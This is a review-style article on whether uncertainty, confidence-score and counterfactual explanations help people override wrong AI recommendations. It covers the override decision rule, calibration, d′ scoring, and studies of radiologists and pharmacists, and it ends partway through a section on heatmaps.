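# Explanations that show uncertainty, alternatives or counterfactuals, and whether they help people override a wrong model

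## When to override a model and how experiments measure it

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model recommends an answer and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram alongside a suggested category, or a judge sees a risk score before ruling on a defendant. The person makes the final decision partly for legal reasons. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes systems. The other reason is that models make mistakes, and the person may know things that the model does not. A doctor has heard the patient describe the pain, while the model has only the scan. To *override* a model is to decide against its recommendation after seeing it.

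Designers often add an explanation to a model's recommendation, hoping it will help people decide whether to override the model. Some explanations state how uncertain the model is, as a number, in words or as a list of answers that remain possible. Others offer alternative answers or courses of action, sometimes with the case for and against each. A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change, for example "with an income £4,000 higher, the model would have approved this loan". Experiments usually compare these with a recommendation without an explanation, or with a *feature-importance explanation*, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output, such as particular words in a review.

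These explanations are meant to help people follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They might instead make people more willing, or less willing, to follow the model whether it is right or wrong. The two outcomes can look alike in a table of results. To tell them apart, an experiment needs a rule for when overriding is correct and a way to score what people did.

### The override rule

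Take a choice with two options. A model looks at a photograph of a mole and recommends leaving it alone; the doctor can agree or order a biopsy. Call the chance that the advice is right *p*. Following wrong advice costs A (here, a missed cancer) and overriding right advice costs B (a needless biopsy). If the doctor follows, the expected loss is (1 − p) × A. If the doctor overrides, it is p × B. Overriding is better when p × B is smaller than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to

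**override when p < A / (A + B).**

With A = 9 and B = 1, the threshold is 0.9. A doctor who thinks the advice is 85% likely to be right should still override it, because following wrong advice would be nine times as bad as overriding right advice. If the model recommends a biopsy instead, the two losses swap and the threshold drops to 0.1. The rule reduces to "go with whatever is more likely" only when both mistakes are equally bad.

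The rule assumes that a person who overrides wrong advice will choose the right answer. That is true with two options, but with five, a person can correctly reject the model's answer and still pick another wrong one, so overriding helps less often. The rule also requires *p* to be the chance that the advice is right in this case, given everything the person knows. The model's overall accuracy is only a starting point for estimating it. A *confidence score*, the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right, can be used as *p* only if it has good *calibration*, meaning that answers with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

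The same rule can also be written as a threshold for how strongly the details of a case must favour the advice, given the model's track record. Suppose 80% of the advice is right, so the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. With A = 9 and B = 1, following it requires odds of 9 to 1, so the details of the case must raise the odds by a factor of 2.25. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people who work with AI, gives the general formula for this threshold and defines over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". By that definition, someone who reviews biopsies may rely too much on AI even if their habits would be acceptable for reviewing film recommendations.

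An explanation helps if it lowers the person's estimate of *p* when the advice is wrong and raises it when the advice is right. If it lowers the estimate by the same amount whether the advice is right or wrong, people override both right and wrong advice more often.

### What wrong advice did to radiologists

Mammography gives the clearest example of how badly people can fail to override a wrong model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (May 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide the next steps in care. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

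| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced readers chose the correct category less than half the time. Those readers had more than 15 years in the job on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced readers had an understandable reason to defer to the system. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that they gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two.

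These numbers do not predict what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The comparison is also between cases with right suggestions and cases with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the same readers would have done on those 12 images without a suggestion.

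A newer eye-tracking study does include that comparison. As Sánchez describes it, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers also looked at those images less when they had the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study is small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but a 32-point fall on the same images is difficult to attribute to hard cases. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to AI.

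Dratsch's proposed remedies, in the RSNA release, include showing users the system's confidence and teaching them how it reasons. Both depend on people using the information to pick out the wrong suggestions. People might instead trust every suggestion a little less, which in this study would have raised accuracy on the 12 cases where the suggestion was wrong and lowered it on the other 28.

### Scoring what people do

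Researchers sort decisions by whether the model's advice was right and whether the person followed it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) gives the definitions most researchers use. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, *underreliance* is rejecting right advice, and *appropriate reliance* is following right advice and overriding wrong advice.

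Neither error rate means much without the other, because a person can avoid all overreliance by ignoring the model and all underreliance by always obeying it. An explanation should improve *discrimination*, which is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, as shown by following right advice more often than wrong advice. In a *general shift*, the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice rise or fall by about the same amount.

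Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two things apart independently of how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of right advice a person follows and F the share of wrong advice the person follows. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). A d′ of zero means that the person follows right and wrong advice equally often; higher is better. A companion number, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], captures the general leaning. It is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it. A general shift moves c and leaves d′ roughly where it was. The reason for the detour through the bell curve is that percentage points are not all equal: going from 95% to 99% takes a much larger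 change in z than going from 50% to 54%.

A person who sees only a few wrong recommendations may well follow all or none of them, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to each count, and advises estimating d′ over several tasks.

Berger and colleagues applied this scheme to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, rearrest and other matters, and their results differed from those of the mammography experiment. When a person's first answer clashed with the AI's and the AI was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Following 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice gives a d′ of about 0.4, which means that people were poor at telling right advice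 from wrong, and it also shows a strong bias towards their own opinions. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, people in these datasets lost more by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice. Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 conditions with explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination in those conditions.

### Why accuracy alone can pick the wrong winner

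Most experiments report how often people's final decisions were right. That number depends heavily on how often the model was wrong, which the researchers choose.

Two hypothetical groups see different explanations. Group 1 follows 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, while Group 2 follows 80% and 40%. There are again two options, so overriding wrong advice gives the right answer.

| | Advice wrong in 20 of 100 cases | Advice wrong in 50 of 100 cases |
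|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 72 + 6 = 78% correct | 45 + 15 = 60% correct |
| Group 2 | 64 + 12 = 76% correct | 40 + 30 = 70% correct |

The first number in each sum is how many times people followed right advice, and the second is how many times they overrode wrong advice. Each group behaves the same way in every column, but which group scores higher depends on how often the advice is wrong. The groups tie when it is wrong in 25 of 100 cases. A researcher will recommend the first explanation after testing with a model that is wrong less often than that, and the second after testing with one that is wrong more often.

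Group 2 is better at telling right advice from wrong in both columns, with a d′ of 1.10 against 0.76. In the left-hand column this gives it no advantage in score, because its members also override 16 correct recommendations. Someone who followed every recommendation would score 80% there, higher than either group.

The result changes again when we bring back the unequal losses. With A = 9 and B = 1, group 1 in the left-hand column follows 14 pieces of wrong advice and overrides 8 pieces of right advice, for a total loss of 134. Group 2 loses 88, and always following the advice loses 180. With these values, group 2 has the lowest loss whenever the advice is wrong in more than about 4 cases in 100. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equal weight, so reporting only accuracy implicitly assumes that they are equally bad.

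A real experiment shows a similar reversal. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into three categories, which people working alone did with around 80% accuracy. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with highlighted words. Others saw the evidence for and against each category, with no recommendation. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants who saw the recommendation gave more accurate final answers. When it was 65% accurate, those who saw only the evidence tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their overreliance on the AI was clearly lower at 65%. The experiment doesn't match the worked example exactly, because the two accuracy levels came from different models and the quality of the highlighted evidence changed along with the error rate.

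*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a general shift toward following advice, whether right or wrong. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice that combined a reading of the photographs and a reading of the specifications, and some also saw the two readings separately. The advice was 75% accurate whether or not the readings agreed, but participants still treated agreement as a sign that it was right. Those who saw the separate readings followed right advice more often than those who saw only the combined advice (77.4% against 67.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

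When the model is 75% accurate, those rates give about 67% correct decisions, up from 62%. But d′ rises only from 0.31 to 0.38, and if the advice were wrong half the time, the gain would be less than one percentage point. Decisions improved mostly because people followed the model more often and it was usually right.

### First answers and lucky guesses

Counting decisions that match the advice also doesn't show whether people relied on it, since a doctor who agrees with the model's "benign" may have already thought so. Experimenters therefore often ask for an answer first, show the advice, and allow a revision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, 20 of which use a sequence of this kind. This lets experimenters measure how many people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how many who started out right kept their answer after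 receiving wrong advice.

Asking people to answer before they see the model's advice is somewhat artificial, since an expert in a hurry may never form an opinion before looking at the screen. Researchers also define overreliance as different fractions, so the same percentage in two papers can describe quite different behaviour. Ma and colleagues divide the number of wrong final answers that followed wrong advice by the number of cases in which the advice was wrong. Raees and Papangelis list a definition that counts only correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones, and divides them by all cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed.

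Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think the usual definition has a deeper problem, because it is based on outcomes. If someone follows advice that had a 95% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, the usual scoring counts this as overreliance, even though the decision was correct by the override rule (with equal losses). Guo and colleagues also point out a contradiction in published results. Teams of people and AI often beat the people alone but lose to the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet by the standard count, most of the lost accuracy comes from people accepting bad advice.

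Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, has the better expected payoff. Part of the shortfall comes from following the AI at the wrong overall rate. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases at that rate. These two parts correspond to c and d′ but are measured in payoff, so a mistake between two nearly equal options counts for little. This method is probably better when researchers can state the payoffs. The simpler rates remain useful for comparing explanations on the same cases, since bad luck then affects both groups similarly.

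### Trust is not reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust the system instead of measuring what they do. Raees and Papangelis argue that this cannot show appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice. People may report high trust in a model because it tends to agree with them, or distrust a model that they have to use anyway. A trust rating is also usually one number for the whole system, but people decide whether to override a model case by case, so a rating of six out of seven could come from someone who follows the model only when it is right or from someone who always follows it.

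People's trust in a system is only loosely related to how much they follow it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the system more also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. But within each of the three explanation conditions the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two of them and a statistically insignificant −0.17 in the third. The reason for this reversal is unclear, and it may not replicate, but it makes trust ratings a weak basis for choosing an explanation.

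Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a wider gap between ratings and behaviour. Their participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. People who had used an assistant that was always wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed it on 61% of final trials. Elsewhere in the experiments, ratings mostly matched behaviour, so they are still of some use.

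Telling participants the correct answer after each conversation made the larger difference. With that feedback, they followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without it, they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time.

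## Confidence scores shown beside a prediction

A confidence score is specific to each case, unlike a model's overall accuracy, so it gives people a reason to check some cases more carefully than others. A pharmacist who sees 99% beside one bottle of pills and 55% beside the next knows to look twice at the second. A number is simpler than a verbal hedge, a list of possible answers or a counterfactual explanation of the score. Experimenters have tested confidence scores, or something close to them, with online workers, pharmacists and radiologists.

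### Where the score comes from

A model that sorts cases into categories usually computes a raw score for each category and then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The standard conversion, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the model gives a mole a raw score of 2.0 for "benign" and 0.5 for "malignant", the two powers are 7.39 and 1.65, so the probabilities are 82% and 18%. The model's answer is "benign" and its confidence score is 82%.

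That number comes from a single network, and a second network trained on the same data might produce quite a different one. Developers can therefore train an *ensemble* of several networks, each from a different random starting point, and average their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less computation, runs one network many times and switches off a random selection of its units on each run. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues used dropout in a system that identifies pills from photographs. They ran the network 50 times on each photograph and showed pharmacists a histogram of the resulting probabilities.

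### Calibration

The override rule works with a confidence score only if the score is well calibrated, and developers can measure any miscalibration. Suppose a model makes 200 predictions and gives each of them one of two scores.

| Confidence score | Predictions | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 82 | 8 points |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of predictions, is 5 points. Even an average gap this small can reverse decisions. If following wrong advice is six times as bad as overriding right advice, a person should override advice that has less than about an 86% chance of being right. A person who takes the 90% score at face value will follow all 100 of those recommendations. Because the true rate is 82%, they should instead override them unless something else about the case favours the advice. Given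 enough past cases with known answers, a developer can fix this by relabelling 90% as 82% and 60% as 58%.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help people find wrong answers. A model that is right in 75% of cases would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "75%" to every answer. To be useful, the scores also have to differ between cases, with the wrong answers concentrated among the low scores.

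Calibration also holds only for the kind of cases on which developers measured it. A score that fits patients at one hospital may be badly off at another with older scanners or sicker patients. Softmax makes the problem worse, because the probabilities must add up to 100% across the categories in the network's training data. If the photograph shows a pill that was never in the catalogue, the network still divides the 100% among pills that were, and one of them may get 95%. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) used the class probability as their measure of certainty and excluded images unlike the training data. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a clinic has no such filter, and people most need a warning when a case is unfamiliar.

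### Noise in the case and thin training data

A model can be uncertain because the input does not contain enough information to decide, as when an X-ray is blurred or two diseases look identical at that stage. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more training would not reduce it. A model can also be uncertain because it has seen few cases of this kind. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more training examples would reduce.

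The distinction affects whether a doctor should override the model. If the image is ambiguous, the doctor will probably struggle to interpret it too, and the sensible response is to order another test. If the model was trained on three cases of a rare disease and the doctor has seen fifty, the doctor's judgment is likely to be better.

A single score of 55% is consistent with both. An ensemble gives some help, because its members tend to agree about noise and disagree where the training data were thin. Take two images, each rated by five networks:

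| Probabilities of disease from five networks | Average | Total uncertainty | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 55%, 55%, 55%, 55% | 55% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 5%, 20%, 75%, 80%, 95% | 55% | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Uncertainty here is measured as entropy, which is 0 when the probability is 0% or 100% and 1 when it is 50%. The total is the entropy of the average probability, the noise column is the average entropy of the five separate probabilities, and disagreement is the total minus the noise. A doctor who saw only the average probabilities would treat the two images alike. The method can still miss errors, because networks trained on the same data can all give high scores to the same wrong answer.

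Displays often show only total uncertainty. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that outlines infected tissue on MRI scans and colours each pixel by the entropy of 150 combined predictions. A lesion with a naturally blurred edge could get the same colour as one of a kind that is rare in the networks' training data. Duan and colleagues also warn that their cut-off for an unreliable outline, an average uncertainty of 0.52, needs recalibrating for other scanners or types of MRI.

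### Overriding when the score is low

A low confidence score means that the model is less reliable than usual, but the person may be even less reliable, so a low score alone is not enough reason to override the model.

Suppose that in 100 low-score cases with two options, the model is right in 60 and a person working alone is right in 50. If both are right in 35 of them, they disagree in 40 cases, of which the model is right in 25 and the person in 15. A different overlap would change the number of disagreements, but the model would still be right in ten more of them than the person. When the two mistakes are equally bad, someone who insists on their own answer in every low-score case therefore does worse than someone who follows the model, with ten fewer correct decisions, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. To gain from overriding, people must either be more accurate than the model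 in these cases or be able to tell in which disagreements they are likely to be right.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. They based each prediction on eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 40 more. In each case they gave their own answer, saw information from the model, and then chose whether to submit their answer or the model's. They earned 5 cents if the submitted answer was correct and lost 2 cents if it was wrong. Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people. The researchers had checked the scores and found them very well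 calibrated. They also drew equal numbers of cases from each band of scores between 50% and 100%, so that many were uncertain.

When the confidence scores were hidden, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Showing the scores made them switch much more often when the score was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the model's answer.

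But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final decisions. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model in every band of scores. In the high bands they seldom disagreed with the model, so the extra switching affected few cases. In the low bands their own answers were no better than the model's, because they also struggled with the cases the model found hard.

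Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most useful fact, from the model and telling those participants so. This made little difference, perhaps because the weaker model was still 83% accurate on ordinary test cases, compared with 84% for the full model. They suggest that scores would help more where people and models make different mistakes. In a small follow-up, nine people saw a feature-importance explanation instead of the score. They switched at about the same rate at all levels of confidence, so the explanation did not substitute for the score, although the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

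In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) found that people were more accurate when shown confidence scores. Their 201 online participants named plants and animals in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels that the system had ranked. Those who also saw a probability and a coloured bar beside each label chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. Always picking the top label would have scored 59%, so participants could have gained those five points by deferring to the system more often. Accuracy rose more on plants (46% to 53%), which participants said they knew less about, than on animals (59% to 63%). That pattern also fits deference better than skilled overriding.

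### Fitting the score to the person's own confidence

People combine a confidence score with how sure they already are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence participants reported beforehand cut their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that combining the two can go wrong even when the score is perfectly calibrated and the person is sensible.

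They define a sensible person as someone who never becomes less willing to act when the model's score or their own confidence rises. For example, a sensible doctor who would treat a patient at a score of 60% would also treat the patient at 75%, if nothing else changed. They prove that in some situations, every decision rule such a person could follow is worse than the best available rule.

In an invented example, a model estimates the chance that a treatment will help each of 200 patients, and a doctor forms an opinion before seeing the estimate.

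| Share of patients helped by treatment | Model's score 60% | Model's score 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Doctor confident | 18 of 30 (60%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| All patients | 60 of 100 (60%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because treatment helps 81% of the patients the doctor is confident about and 54% of the others. But among the patients the doctor doubts will benefit, those with higher scores are less likely to benefit. This could happen if scars from old operations raise the model's score, while the doctor knows about the operations and doubts the treatment because of them.

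If both mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to treat everyone except the 30 doubtful patients with a score of 75%, which leads to 59 mistakes. A doctor who is more willing to treat when the score is higher can't arrive at that policy, and can do no better than treating everyone, which leads to 65 mistakes. Someone with the table in front of them could use the better policy, but the argument is that people who see one case at a time are unlikely to discover that they should sometimes trust a 75% less than a 60%.

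Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property *human-alignment*. It requires that if the model's score and the person's confidence are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the true chance of the outcome is at least as high too. When this holds exactly, some sensible rule is the best rule, and when it holds approximately, the loss is bounded by the size of the violation.

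One way to do this is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the scores separately at each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the doubtful doctor would see 40% where the old display showed 75%. The system then needs a measure of the person's confidence before it shows its score. It also needs far more data. Three levels of human confidence and eight bands of scores make 24 groups, so even 30 cases per group would require 720 cases with known answers.

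To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed about 15,000 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. As the theory assumes, people raised their estimates whenever the model's score was higher, whatever they had thought before. People with the model did better than people alone on all four tasks, but they beat the model alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was almost perfect. This is suggestive at best, because there were only four tasks and they also differ in many other ways. The researchers say a proper test would vary alignment within a single task.

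*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with 703 people, who played an online card game with a model whose alignment the experimenters could adjust. Players made better decisions when the model was better aligned. Multicalibrating the model's confidence scores to the players' own confidence improved both alignment and decisions. A theoretical follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), adds that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best decision policy more efficiently.

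A card game is a favourable setting, because the experimenters know the true odds and can collect as many rounds as they like. Asking people how confident they are is also difficult in practice, because their confidence in themselves drifts towards the confidence the AI displays, according to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). Among people whose self-assessment got worse, a confident display made most of them overconfident, and they then rejected more of the AI's correct answers. A system that adapts to the user's confidence would therefore have to ask about it before showing any score, and even then its earlier scores might have influenced the answer.

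### The pharmacist trial

In most of these experiments, people had no information that the model lacked. Pharmacists checking pills are in a better position because they can compare the pill in the bottle with a picture of the correct one. In a randomized trial published in April 2025, Lester and colleagues had 30 licensed US pharmacists each do 100 mock checks with AI help and 100 without, in random order. On each check, the pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle.

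Half of the pharmacists had "black-box" help, which used check marks to show whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched. The other half had "uncertainty-aware" help, which added the histogram of probabilities. The researchers had lowered the system's accuracy at identifying pills from over 98% to 79% so that there would be enough mistakes to study. In three of the 100 checks, the system misidentified the pill but still correctly advised rejecting the bottle, so its advice was right in 82 checks.

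| Advice | Checks | Correct decisions, no AI | Correct decisions, black-box | Correct decisions, uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a misfilled bottle (right) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept a correct bottle (right) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Accept a misfilled bottle (wrong) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject a correct bottle (wrong) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

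The two AI groups saw the same images. The no-AI figures come from a different set and are the rates for all misfilled and all correct bottles, so comparisons with that column are rough.

Overall, the pharmacists made the correct decision 94.2% of the time with black-box help, 93.1% with uncertainty-aware help and 91.3% with no help, so accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram than with black-box help. Lester and colleagues still prefer the histogram, mainly because a misfilled bottle can injure a patient while a needless rejection only leads to a second check. They describe it as a safeguard against bad advice to accept a misfilled bottle, but the evidence for this is very weak. Only two checks were of this kind, so each group of 15 made 30 such decisions, and 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions.

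Across both kinds of right advice and both kinds of wrong advice in the table, the black-box group followed 97.2% of right advice and 19.3% of wrong advice, while the uncertainty-aware group followed 94.6% and 14.1%. The resulting d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, is about 2.8 for the black box and 2.7 for the histogram. By this measure, the histogram made people override more often in general but did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

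The pooled figures, however, combine two kinds of recommendation that had different results. When the system advised rejecting a bottle, pharmacists with the histogram followed the advice more often when it was right (96% against 92% without the histogram) and less often when it was wrong (14% against 19%). They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, based on 330 decisions about right advice and 240 about wrong advice in each group. When the system advised accepting a bottle, they followed the advice less often whether it was right or wrong. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more likely to reject any bottle. This explanation fits three of the four cases, but when the system wrongly advised rejecting a correct bottle, the histogram group rejected it less often.

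Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how common misfilled bottles are. For every 100 checks in the trial, the histogram group accepted about 1.2 misfilled bottles and rejected about 5.7 correct ones, while the black-box group accepted about 2.3 misfilled bottles and rejected about 3.5 correct ones. The histogram is better if accepting a misfilled bottle is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary double-check, which it surely is.

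In the trial, 24 of the 100 bottles were misfilled, far more than a pharmacy would see. The trial report cites a dispensing error rate of 15 in 1,000. At that rate, and with advice that was nearly always right, the same behaviour would lead to about 50 extra double-checks per 1,000 bottles and less than one extra misfilled bottle caught, or close to 80 extra checks for each additional catch. This is only a rough estimate, because pharmacists might behave differently with a more accurate system, whose histograms would mostly show one tall bar. Still, it suggests that the false alarms deserve more weight than they get in the trial's conclusion.

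Pharmacists were more cautious with the histogram, but they decided faster than with the black box in all four situations, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds. They took 5.4 seconds with the histogram and 6.3 with the black box when the system rightly advised rejecting a bottle, and 7.6 and 9.3 seconds when it wrongly did so. The histogram group was also faster than pharmacists without help, except when a false alarm about a correct bottle slowed them down. Black-box help saved no time in any situation. The trial report also summarises a separate analysis of trust ratings, in which the histogram raised pharmacists' trust in the system even though they followed its right advice slightly less often.

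The study had other weaknesses. All participants saw the images in the same order within each block, and the histogram group was on average seven years younger (36 against 43). With 15 people in each group, a few unusually careful pharmacists could account for part of the difference.

### How radiologists used probabilities

The largest experiment with professionals is in radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, and with and without probabilities from CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. The radiologists gave their own probability that each abnormality was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read the same patients in every experimental condition, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers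 could see how the model's probability changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

The model came closer to this standard than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw the model's probabilities, the average distance between their estimates and the model's fell by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the model lacked, improved their accuracy by 4%.

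Gains and losses cancelled out on average. Radiologists were more accurate when they saw a probability near zero, but a probability in the middle of the range made them less accurate than they would have been with no AI. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. This casts doubt on the idea that an uncertain score is a useful signal to rely on one's own judgment, because these radiologists could see that the model was uncertain and its probability still made them less accurate.

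To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to write in odds, where 20% is 1 to 4 and 50% is 1 to 1. They fitted the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds),

where the strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. For the ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1. For the radiologists, d was 0.88 and b was only 0.26.

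The low value of b means the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and the AI supplies new evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The correct estimate is then 50%, but a radiologist using the estimated weights would reach only about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. It can't alone explain why the AI made anyone's estimates worse, since a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the best estimate.

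The harm came from a different error, *signal dependence neglect*, in which radiologists treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In one example, 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 60% chance that the patient has it. The AI usually gives 70% for X-rays that look like this, but this time it gives 30%. This unusually low figure is evidence against the disease, so the radiologist should go below 60%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap compares the AI's 30% with the 10% of patients who have the condition, takes it as further evidence for the disease, and, with the estimated weights, goes up to 67%.

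In about 23% of readings, ignoring the overlap led radiologists to adjust their assessments in the wrong direction, and the AI reduced their accuracy. The AI improved accuracy in the 25% of readings where ignoring the overlap did not lead to overreaction, and slightly reduced it in the remaining half. A model in which radiologists both ignored the overlap and showed automation neglect fitted the data much better than versions in which they accounted for the overlap. It also reproduced the loss of accuracy at middling probabilities, which automation neglect alone did not.

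Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the AI should decide some cases alone and that most of the others should go to a radiologist who does not see its output. Few cases should go to a radiologist who does see it, though many more should if radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment correctly. Multicalibration might avoid the errors they make in combining the two, because a score fitted to the radiologist's own estimate would already account for the information that the radiologist and the AI share. Radiologists might then report their estimates strategically to influence the result, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave for future work.

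Radiologists in the experiment never saw a bare recommendation such as "abnormal". The experiment therefore measures the effect of showing probabilities compared with no AI, and can't show whether a recommendation without a number would have been better or worse. CheXpert also dates from 2019. A stronger model would make automation neglect more harmful, because radiologists would be underweighting better evidence.

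### Certainty after a heatmap

Other medical studies are harder to interpret because of how they presented the score. Jungmann and colleagues asked four radiologists to classify 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. All the lesions were BI-RADS category 4, meaning suspicious enough for a biopsy, and biopsy results were used as the correct answers. The radiologists first classified the images without help. Six weeks later they classified them again, then saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the model, followed by its prediction and certainty. They could change their answer after each display.

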